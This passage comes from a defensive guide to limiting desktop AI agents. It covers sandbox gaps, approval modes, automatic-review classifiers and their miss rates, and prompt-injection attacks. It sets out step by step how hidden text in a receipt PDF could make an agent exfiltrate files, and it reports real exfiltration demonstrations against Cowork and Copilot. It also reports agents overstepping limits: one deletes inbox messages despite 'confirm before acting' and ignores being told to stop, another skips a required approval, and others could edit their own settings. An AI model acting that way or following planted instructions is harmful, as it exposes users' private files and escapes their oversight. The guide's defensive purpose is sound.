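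| Operating-system sandbox | Commands going outside permitted locations | Tools that run outside the sandbox | Low on a Mac, slightly higher on Linux |
| Container | The agent inside it opening files the user hasn't shared | Shared folders and kernel flaws | Moderate, with extra software to maintain |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate kernel | Shared folders and tools that run outside it | Memory, disk space and often more setup |
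| Separate account | Programs in that account opening the user's private files | Files that every account can read | A second sign-in and moving files |

For the expense report, choosing the right folder matters more than the strength of the barrier around it. An agent in a virtual machine can still reach 12,000 files if all of Documents is mounted. A stronger barrier helps more when the agent runs commands or opens documents from strangers, such as receipts from unfamiliar sellers.

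### Default settings in current products

Products differ in whether they turn on a sandbox by default. Claude Code's sandbox for commands starts off disabled, and so does OpenClaw's sandbox, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. By contrast, course slides from UT Austin say that a fresh installation of Codex can by default write only in the workspace, the folder the user has opened for the session, and has no network access.

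OpenAI is replacing that older setting with permission profiles, which were still in beta. Codex has three built-in profiles. `:read-only` prevents commands from changing files, `:workspace` lets them write in the workspace and in temporary folders, and `:danger-full-access` removes the local sandbox. Users can also write their own.

If a sandbox can't start, the software must either refuse the command or run it without protection. Codex refuses when macOS can't enforce the chosen limits. Claude Code instead runs commands unsandboxed if a required component is missing, unless the user sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user usually gets a prompt first, but an earlier rule that allows the command also approves the retry. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

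Docker supports a Gemini coding agent, not Gemini Spark, so Docker's microVMs don't further restrict access to the local folders a user links to Spark.

#### OpenClaw's three profiles

OpenClaw's setup on Windows offers three permission profiles. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, describes what each one allows:

| Profile | What the agent can do |
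|---|---|
| Read-only | See the screen and device information, without running commands |
| Standard | Also run commands, edit files, and convert speech to text and text to speech |
| Full access | Also use the camera, location and browser control |

The user can adjust individual abilities within a profile, for example by always allowing location but requiring the agent to ask before each screen capture.

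These profiles limit types of action, but none restricts the agent to particular folders. The "Read-only" profile also differs from read-only access to a folder. An agent with this profile could see a bank statement open on the screen, but it couldn't save an expense report. The receipts job needs Standard, which includes commands, so the user has to set the folder limit separately.

OpenClaw's sandbox can limit which folders an agent reaches. By default, tools in the sandbox use their own isolated folder and can't reach the agent's normal workspace, according to OpenClaw's *Workspace access*. The `ro` setting lets them read that workspace but disables the tools for writing and editing, so a job that reads from one folder and writes to another needs extra configuration.

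OpenClaw's sandbox contains only the tools, not the gateway, which is the program that receives messages and directs the agent. On PCs that support it, OpenClaw's *Windows* recommends a version of the gateway that runs isolated from the user's Windows account. On other PCs, setup installs the gateway in Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. WSL normally gives those programs access to the Windows drives, so it doesn't limit folder access by itself. With either version, the user can approve a companion app that lets the agent view the screen and run commands in Windows.

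Another setting, "elevated", lets commands run outside the sandbox. In OpenClaw, this setting, the sandbox and the list of permitted tools are separate controls, so changing one may not change the others. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the current limits.

### Where the boundary has gaps

#### Terminal commands

A folder limit on Claude's file tools doesn't always apply to its terminal commands. Anthropic's *Code in Claude Desktop on 3P* covers the coding side of the Claude app for companies that get their models through another provider. If an administrator lists the permitted folders, Claude's file tools can't open the user's documents outside them. Sandboxed commands can still read files outside those folders, though they can't change any except temporary ones. So if a text file of account numbers is in another folder, the file tool can't open it, but `cat`, a command that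 prints a file's contents, may still work.

The folder list offers less protection on Windows, where Claude Code doesn't sandbox commands and the list doesn't limit what they read or change. An administrator can set `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which confines the file tools to the working folders and hides most of the home folder from sandboxed commands. Without a working sandbox, the setting's only effect on commands is that it can make Claude ask before running one that appears to read outside the working folders.

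In Claude Code, the sandbox rule `denyRead` stops commands from reading a file but doesn't affect the built-in Read tool. The University of Vermont's guide to these settings lists permission rules for the built-in tools and sandbox rules for commands as separate controls, enforced in different places. Someone who sets only one may think a file is off limits when the agent can still open it.

In the company version of Claude Desktop on Windows, file tools can open a connected folder on a USB stick, but commands in Cowork's sandbox can't reach the stick. A user who tested access only with a command would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't reach the files on the stick.

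#### Connectors on the computer

Many connectors run as separate programs on the user's computer. In Claude Code, these local connectors run outside the command sandbox, with the user's full access. For example, a user might install a connector that extracts tables from PDFs and accepts the path of any file. If the agent gives it the path of a tax return, the connector can open the return even though the file tools can't. The agent may do this by mistake, even if the connector works correctly.

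OpenAI's permission profiles are similarly limited. They govern commands that run on the user's computer, while connectors, the browser and computer use have their own controls. Administrators of Claude Desktop can turn off local connectors, which leaves cloud sessions with only the folder-limited file tools. A person setting up the expense report at home can skip installing local connectors, since the job doesn't need them.

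#### Computer use

Computer use has no sandbox in Claude's products. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude works on the user's actual desktop and asks for permission app by app. An agent with permission to use Preview, the Mac's document viewer, could probably open a tax return through Preview's Open dialog without any folder check. macOS might even treat the file as one the user meant to open.

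Permission for one app can also affect another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email app, which may open Chrome even if the user never allowed it. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. The company advises against using the feature with apps that hold health, financial or other personal records.

#### Files that run later

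An agent can also get around a sandbox by writing to a file that a program outside the sandbox later uses. For example, if the agent changes a script in the connected folder and the user later runs it from an ordinary terminal, the script has the user's full access. OpenAI therefore advises caution about letting an agent write to scripts, shared folders and similar places. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to several such files even inside a writable folder, including its own settings. A folder of receipts needs no scripts, so the user can reduce this risk by keeping scripts out of it.

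### Why the home folder is a poor choice

Connecting the home folder prevents most further access requests, but it also gives the agent access to hidden files that many users never see and that can matter more than their documents.

Programmers often keep SSH keys in their home folder. These files let a computer sign in to other machines without a password, so an attacker who obtains an unprotected key may be able to enter those machines long after the agent's session has ended. The home folder also holds the terminal's start-up files, which contain commands that run whenever the user opens a new terminal window. An agent that can edit these files can make its own code run later, outside the sandbox. Many agents also keep their settings in the home folder, and an agent that can change its settings could loosen its own limits.

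In the company version of Claude Desktop, Claude can read every folder on the permitted list, even those marked read-only, according to Anthropic. Marking the home folder read-only prevents changes to it in Cowork but not in Code sessions. Putting the home folder on the list also undermines the stricter setting that hides files from commands, because the home folder then counts as permitted. Anthropic recommends listing folders inside it instead, such as `~/Documents/Claude`.

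### A narrower arrangement for the receipts

Connecting Documents would expose about 86 times as many files as the expense report needs, and connecting the home folder would expose about 1,430 times as many. These ratios don't measure risk. Most of the extra files in the home folder are probably harmless program data, but exposing a single SSH key among them could do more damage than exposing a thousand old letters.

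A narrower arrangement uses two folders. The agent can read the original receipts in one but can't change them, and it saves the report in the other. In Codex, a user could set this up by adapting OpenAI's example of a restricted profile:

```toml
default_permissions = "expenses"

[permissions.expenses]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.expenses.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
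"~/Documents/Receipts" = "read"
```

The user saves these lines in Codex's configuration file and starts the session in a new folder called `Expense reports`, which becomes the writable workspace. The `:root` line blocks the rest of the disk, and `:minimal` restores access to the system files that ordinary commands need. The last line lets Codex read the receipts. Temporary folders stay writable because the profile builds on `:workspace`. On Windows, Codex's weaker sandbox can't enforce every such combination and rejects the ones it can't.

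In the company version of Claude Desktop, an administrator can list the receipts folder with the mode `ro` and the output folder without it. If an agent offers only read-write folders, the user can get most of the same protection with copies:

1. Create a folder called `Expense job` directly inside the home folder, and copy the 140 receipts into it. Copy the files themselves, leaving out any links.
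2. Connect `Expense job` and nothing else. Turn off computer use and any local connectors for this task.
3. Ask for the report in the same folder.
4. Check the report, move it to Documents, then disconnect the folder and delete the copies.

The agent could still damage the copies, but the originals are outside its folder. On a Mac, this also avoids giving the agent's app permission for the whole of Documents, which macOS would probably prompt for if the receipts stayed there. However, other unsandboxed apps can read the copies without a prompt, so the user shouldn't leave them there for weeks. Even with a narrow folder, the agent still sends the contents of the receipts it reads to the model's provider, including any addresses or partial card numbers on them.

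Before the first real run, the user should test each route separately, and can reuse the "copper lantern 58" test file to do so. The user asks the agent to open the file by its full path with a file tool, then to print it with a terminal command. Both attempts should fail. Next, the user puts a symbolic link to the test file inside the connected folder and asks the agent to open the link. This should also fail if the software resolves paths properly.

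Anthropic suggests testing write access by asking Claude to create an empty file called `sandbox-probe` in the home folder. Claude has to run the command itself, because commands the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to try again without the sandbox, the user should decline.

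## Choosing which actions need approval

An approval mode determines which of an agent's actions need the user's consent. It is separate from a folder limit, which determines which files the agent can reach. OpenAI's Codex likewise separates the sandbox from the approval policy, which sets when the agent has to stop and ask. The Friday expense report may need both, because an agent that can open only the receipts folder could still email the report to the wrong person.

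As with folder limits, an instruction in the request doesn't replace the setting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Three modes, and what each one lets through

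Most products offer some version of three modes: the agent asks the user each time, a model reviews actions in the user's place (automatic review), or actions run with no check. Claude Cowork calls these Manual, Auto and Skip. The user can also set each connector tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and the result depends on both the mode and the tool's setting.

Suppose the Friday job grows to include three actions outside the receipts folder. The agent searches the user's email for a missing receipt, saves the report to a shared online drive, and emails it to an accountant. Under the rules on Anthropic's current help page, Cowork would handle them like this:

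| Mode and tool setting | Search email (read) | Save to shared drive (write) | Email the accountant (message) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, "Needs approval" | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Manual, "Always allow" | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Auto, "Needs approval" | Automatic review | Automatic review | Automatic review |
| Auto, "Always allow" | Runs | Automatic review | Automatic review |
| Skip, either setting | Runs | Runs | Runs |

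A tool set to "Blocked" can't run in any mode. A tool set to "Always allow" can send an email with no check in Manual, while Auto would review it first, so Manual isn't always the strictest choice. Someone who switches from Auto to Manual to be careful should also check the tool settings.

Auto is the default on individual and Team plans, and Manual is the default on Enterprise plans. If automatic review keeps blocking actions, Cowork goes back to prompting for approval at each step. In every mode, it prompts for approval before permanently deleting anything.

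OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app has similar modes but prompts the user at a different point. In "Ask for approval" mode, the agent can read and edit files in its workspace and run routine commands without asking. It would open the receipts and save the report there without a prompt, then stop for approval before using the internet to send it. With Auto-review, a second model decides whether the agent may send the report. With Full access, the agent could send it without approval. The user has to enable Auto-review and Full access in the app's settings before they appear in the permissions menu.

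Google's agent for Android Studio, a program for building phone apps, asks for approval by type of action. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, the agent asks before it reads or changes files, runs commands, visits websites or uses MCP servers, unless the user has already approved that kind of action. Reading a file, changing one and sending a message through a connector could therefore each produce a prompt. The user can choose "Allow" to approve an action once or "Always allow" for repeated work.

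Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that the agent may act in Gmail or Google Docs through its web browser even when the user has disconnected that app from Gemini. Disconnecting an app therefore doesn't reliably stop the agent from sending messages.

### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval every time is less safe than it sounds. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so users learn that clicking Allow is nearly always right and start doing it without reading. Researchers call this approval fatigue.

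Anthropic saw approval fatigue within weeks of releasing Claude Code, which at first asked before every write, command and network connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users had stopped reading, because if five actions in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfectly attentive person would still approve 99.5% of all actions. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which is more telling because a plan is easier to judge than a single command and comes up less often.

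Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

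The decline over a session fits approval fatigue well. The low starting rate is harder to interpret, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it made automatic review the default.

People did much better in Yan's independent study in August 2026. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. In a second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user, and that group blocked 53.9%.

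The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount. The session was also short, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had little chance to get used to harmless prompts. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two studies, although an unwanted lounge pass is also a different kind of problem from a destructive command.

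Automatic review still depends on users' attention when it refers doubtful actions to them. In the second group, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to users, who then approved 46% of them.

A third group in the study wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. For private information, "never" would have blocked both unwanted actions without affecting the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

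Yan recruited some of the third group later and didn't assign them randomly, but the result was similar without them. The study can't show why people with standing rules approved more. Still, "ask" only postponed the decision, so it didn't work as a cautious middle option.

#### What the prompt shows

The wording of an approval prompt affects whether users can answer it sensibly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage by agents, and user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what would happen to the files. For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run.

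Anthropic accepts that many Cowork users can't be expected to judge commands such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every `.tmp` file in a folder and its subfolders. A programmer might recognise it, but someone doing expenses would have to guess what it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. It also found that agents could do more than users had asked without leaving their permitted workspace, which a prompt at the workspace boundary wouldn't catch.

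One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's 2025 post *Beyond permission prompts* presented Claude Code's new sandbox as a way to make the agent more secure and more autonomous. Inside the sandbox, Claude can read files and write in its workspace without asking, and the number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

### How users change their settings with experience

Users also choose to see fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the tool asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

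Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether users interrupted in time to prevent harm. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start, and nearly all of them were writing software.

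Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule that let certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules were much broader than they looked. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

### How automatic review works

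Automatic review is supposed to help people who would otherwise turn off the checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether the action may run. This includes commands, web requests, connectors and changes outside the project folder.

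The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage analyzes the same material more carefully and makes the final decision. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

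The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, since these could contain an attacker's instructions. Without this information, if the agent tries to delete `receipts-old`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a file listing or made it up.

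OpenAI's Auto-review feature is narrower, because it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer should refuse, including sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, and destructive actions likely to cause irreversible damage. According to OpenAI, turning the feature on changes who reviews the requests but doesn't widen the sandbox.

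In both designs, the reviewer normally wouldn't see an agent write this Friday's expense report over last Friday's, because the agent is editing a file in its own folder. Anthropic skips review of such edits because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, but a folder of spreadsheets usually doesn't have version control or anything similar.

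#### Published error rates

Automatic review can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

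In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated a statement that sounded like permission as approval for an action it didn't cover. An ambiguous instruction such as "clear out the old receipts" could cause the same mistake.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on much harder tasks. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or level of risk were not. These tasks produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what was permitted, partly because its classifier never saw edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Among the actions it did see, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

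These results came from deliberately ambiguous tasks, while Anthropic's rates came mostly from ordinary work, so the two don't contradict each other. The results also date from April 2026, before Anthropic changed the classifier. In a later pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, those changes reduced the miss rate on invented attacks from 12% to 7%. Most of the favourable evidence still comes from Anthropic or companies it hired, and Willison has asked for more independent confirmation.

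#### A thousand actions, five of them dangerous

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions over several months, five of them dangerous. At Anthropic's first published error rates, automatic review would miss 17% of the five, or 0.85 on average, and stop the other 4.15. It would also block 0.4% of the 995 harmless actions, or about four. The user would see roughly eight blocks, about half of them justified.

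| Who checks | Dangerous actions that run, out of 5 | Harmless actions queried or blocked, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| A person asked every time, at the testers' rate | 4.3 | 995 |
| Automatic review, at Anthropic's rates | 0.85 | 4 |
| Automatic review, at Ji and colleagues' rates for reviewed actions | 3.5 | 317 |
| Nobody | 5 | 0 |

If each of the five dangerous actions independently has a 17% chance of getting through, an average of 0.85 will, and there is a 61% chance that at least one will. The person's row is pessimistic for someone who reads carefully. If they blocked unwanted actions at the same rate as Yan's first group, two of the five would run. Every rate in the table comes from coding, so results for office work could be better or worse.

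### What the July 2026 survey found

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, and compared them with five commercial agents. Their taxonomy divides a permission system into three parts:

- Specification is how the user expresses a rule. Depending on the system, this means choosing from fixed options, writing an ordinary sentence, labelling data as public or private, or writing code.
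- Derivation is how the system turns that into a rule it can apply. It may use the user's choice exactly, translate it by a fixed method, or have a model interpret it. Some systems ask for no rule at all and predict one from the request.
- Enforcement is how the system checks each action. Ordinary code, a model or the user can make the decision.

A user's instruction, such as "ask me before you email anyone", is the specification. Derivation determines whether saving a draft counts as emailing, and enforcement blocks or allows the call.

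Researchers mostly pursued three aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None of the 21 systems fully achieved all three. None had enforcement that was mathematically verified to work, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Only one addressed the possibility that a user might want to keep data from the agent's own provider.

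Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026:

| Agent | How it checked actions | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Asked the user, with some automatic review | Sometimes skipped the question under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Asked the user | Old sessions kept their folder permissions |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission | No way to approve anything in advance |
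| ChatGPT, agent mode | No user permissions for its remote browser | Used Gmail without the approval chat mode required |
| Codex | Asked the user, with optional automatic review | Review covered every tool in a session or none |

The Claude chatbot result matters most for anyone who relies on approval prompts. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but Claude was supposed to ask before creating one.

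In Cowork, a new session started without the old folder permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them, even though a message suggested it wouldn't. So it is safer to delete the old task after finishing with a folder. Cowork's modes have changed since the survey, so some of these details may have changed too.

Their main criticism is that companies make users choose between constant prompts and a model whose decisions they can barely see or control.

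### Whether more prompts protect people better

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages and purchases. This is the first argument for approval prompts, since it seems fair that someone responsible for an email should be able to stop it from being sent. The user also knows things an automatic reviewer can't see, such as which of two accountants left the firm last month. Anthropic concedes that automatic review is arguably a step back for someone who carefully checks every action.

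A person who clicks Allow 1,000 times is formally responsible but provides very little protection. Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, though, and may have been doing different work, so the mode might not explain the whole difference.

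The evidence favours fewer prompts, provided they cover the right actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, asking only about irreversible actions would produce eight prompts per 1,000 tool calls, which is few enough to read properly. The estimate relies on Claude's classifications. About half the calls came from software work, so the share in office work could be quite different.

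### A rule for choosing a mode

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Forbidden actions never run, low-risk actions run without asking, and a person decides the rest. For a desktop agent, a useful measure of damage is whether the action affects anyone besides the user:

| | Affects only the user | Affects other people, money or anything public |
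|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let it run | Use automatic review |
| Hard to undo | Ask each time | Ask each time, or block it if the task doesn't need it |

The agent can read the 140 receipts and save a new report without a prompt, as long as the folder limits are right. Adding the report to a shared drive is easy to reverse but visible to colleagues, so automatic review suits it. Overwriting the only copy of last week's report should need approval, or the user can keep that copy somewhere else. Emailing the accountant should always need approval, and the job doesn't require any payments.

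In Cowork, a user can get close to this with Manual mode by setting email search tools to "Always allow", tools that save to the shared drive or send messages to "Needs approval", and payment tools to "Blocked". The usual Friday job then produces two prompts, one for saving to the drive and one for sending the email. Before relying on this, the user should ask Cowork to send a test message to their own address and check that the prompt appears. Each Friday, they should read the recipient's address and open the attachment before clicking Allow.

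## Guarding against hostile instructions in files and web pages

In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in a file the user wants the agent to read can make the agent send nearby files to an attacker. An approval prompt protects the user only if the agent software displays one. In January 2026, security researchers hid instructions in a Word document and got Claude Cowork to upload a confidential loan document to an account they controlled, and no approval prompt appeared.

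### Why an agent can mistake a document for an instruction

Agent software can label which parts of the model's context come from the user and which come from a document, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But models learn this priority from examples, so they usually but not always follow it.

Conventional computers once had a similar problem, because programs and data share the same memory and an attacker could disguise one as the other. Christodorescu and colleagues point to the hardware remedy, a marker that stops the processor from running anything stored in a given area of memory. Models have no such marker. Attackers can also use software to search for wording that looks harmless to a person but changes what the model does.

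Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would make the agent much less useful. A user may want it to follow the steps in a tax office's guide. Agents also use skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of job, and they learn to use new tools by reading their documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between an attack and a useful change of plan depends on where the text came from and how much it changes the task. A web browser has to make a similar choice when a page loads code from another site, but it has the address the code came from and can confine it, whereas an agent often can't tell who wrote a sentence in its context.

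### From a planted file to a stolen one

An attack on the Friday expense report could go like this:

1. The attacker sends the user an ordinary-looking PDF invoice that also contains tiny white text. The user saves it with the other receipts.
2. On Friday, the user asks for the report, and the agent extracts the text from each PDF. The extracted text has no colour or size, so the hidden lines look like the rest of the invoice.
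3. The hidden lines describe the theft as a routine part of processing the invoice, and the model accepts this.
4. The agent looks for a valuable file among those it can open, then makes a tool call that sends the file to the attacker.
5. The agent finishes the expense report. The stolen file is still in its folder, so the user may notice nothing.

A folder limit doesn't prevent this, because it controls which files the agent can open, not where their contents go afterwards. If the user has left a bank statement among the receipts, the agent can already read it. The limit does protect the tax return in another folder, so it restricts what a thief can take.

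### Three conditions for an attack

Anthropic tells Cowork users that an attack can succeed only if Claude can both read content from outside the sources the user trusts and take actions that could harm the user. PromptArmor, which assesses the security of AI products, also considers which data the agent can access. An attacker needs all three conditions to steal files, so removing any one of them protects the user's files from theft.

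| Condition | How to remove it for the expense report | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads untrusted content | Enter receipts from unfamiliar sellers by hand and turn off web access | An attacker may forge a receipt from a familiar seller |
| The agent can reach something valuable | Connect a folder that holds only copies of this week's receipts | The receipts themselves may show addresses or partial card numbers |
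| The agent can act or send data out | Turn off connectors, the browser and network access, and email the report yourself | Hidden text may still change the figures in the report |

Untrusted content is the hardest of these to remove because receipts come from other people. Stopping the agent from sending anything causes little inconvenience by comparison, since the user can attach the report to an email in under a minute, and can look up an exchange rate and paste it into the request.

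An attacker may want to change what the agent writes rather than steal files. Hidden text could make the agent record a €90 meal as €900, or put a different bank account number on a reimbursement form. The agent can do this with only the access it needs to write the report, so the user should compare the total with the card statement before sending the report.

### Demonstrations against real products

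#### Claude Cowork, January 2026

PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after Anthropic released Cowork. The researchers connected Cowork to a folder of property records that included confidential appraisals and loan estimates. They then uploaded a Word document disguised as a real-estate skill, with instructions hidden in white, one-point text, and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the folder.

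Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine that blocked nearly every internet address but allowed Anthropic's service. The hidden text supplied a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork used that key to upload the largest available file, which included financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. The attacker could then ask Claude about the file's contents. Cowork had opened only files in the connected folder, so the folder limit had worked.

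PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test with a malicious guide for software developers, the stronger Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records. The tests prove that the attack was possible, but PromptArmor didn't report how many attempts either test took, so the attack's reliability is unknown.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the underlying weakness to Anthropic before Cowork existed. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025, and PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access after the demonstration.

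#### Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, May to August 2026

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that works with the user's email, Teams messages and online files. It doesn't need access to the laptop's disk, but many people sync their Documents folder to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, where the agent can read it.

In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, researchers uploaded an 81-line skill with five malicious lines and asked the agent to recap the week's work. The agent collected download links that open files without a password. It then sent the user a Teams message with images whose web addresses contained the links. When the user opened the message, Teams tried to load the images and so sent the links to the attacker's server.

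The agent didn't ask permission before sending its own user an email or Teams message, although according to Microsoft's documentation it asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams. No setting changed this. Watching the agent wouldn't have helped either, because its activity log never showed the message's contents.

The attack worked in all five trials, but that is a small sample. An attack that succeeds only 55% of the time would produce the same result about one time in 20. The attack worked even with Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models then available, which found and leaked more documents than the model the product chose automatically. PromptArmor also pointed out that people are likely to schedule a weekly recap, so the theft could repeat with nobody watching. An expense report scheduled for every Friday carries the same risk.

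PromptArmor considered this a risk of the product's design, not a single bug. It suggested that administrators block downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's storage for shared files. Blocking downloads also prevents people from printing those files or opening them in the Word and Excel apps, so many offices would find it hard to accept.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a second weakness the company found in the same product. A malicious script in a skill could get around the sandbox's network block by using a file-syncing service outside the sandbox. An attacker could then read the user's emails and files, even after the user clicked the stop button. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with the problem.

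#### OpenAI's Mac apps, July to September 2026

Images could also leak private data from OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac. The app automatically loaded any web image the model included in a reply, according to *CVE-2026-14898 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model write an image address containing private data, and the app would send out that data when it displayed the reply, without the user clicking anything. OffSeq lists version 26.527.31326 as fixed, and NVD knew of no real attacks.

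Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI repaired in its ChatGPT app for the Mac on 25 September. One of the app's components accepted commands without checking where they came from. Unlike prompt injection, the attack required the attacker to get a malicious program onto the Mac first. The attacker could then use that program to control ChatGPT, read the user's whole chat history, and have ChatGPT open a browser or other apps.

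Patrick Wardle, who had also found the weakness in Muse, wrote a working demonstration of the attack in about a dozen lines of code. He compared AI assistants to a doorman with the keys to every room. Clubic's *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations* reports that many users had given the app Full Disk Access, and that macOS gave no warning because the commands seemed to come from OpenAI's software. Nobody had identified any victims when OpenAI released the fix in version 26.924.20706. Making the model better at spotting hostile text wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the commands didn't come from a document. Installing updates and withholding Full Disk Access would help.

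Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes another flaw in Codex. Because of how Codex handled configuration files, a malicious folder could run the attacker's code with the user's privileges as soon as the user opened it in Codex. Researchers reported the flaw on 2 June, and OpenAI had issued an update by the time the details became public on 10 September. A user who downloads a folder of receipts should still move the receipts into a new, empty folder before starting the agent.

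### How often attacks succeed

The most useful comparison comes from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. It measures how often an attacker succeeds with prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results from July 2026:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
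| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
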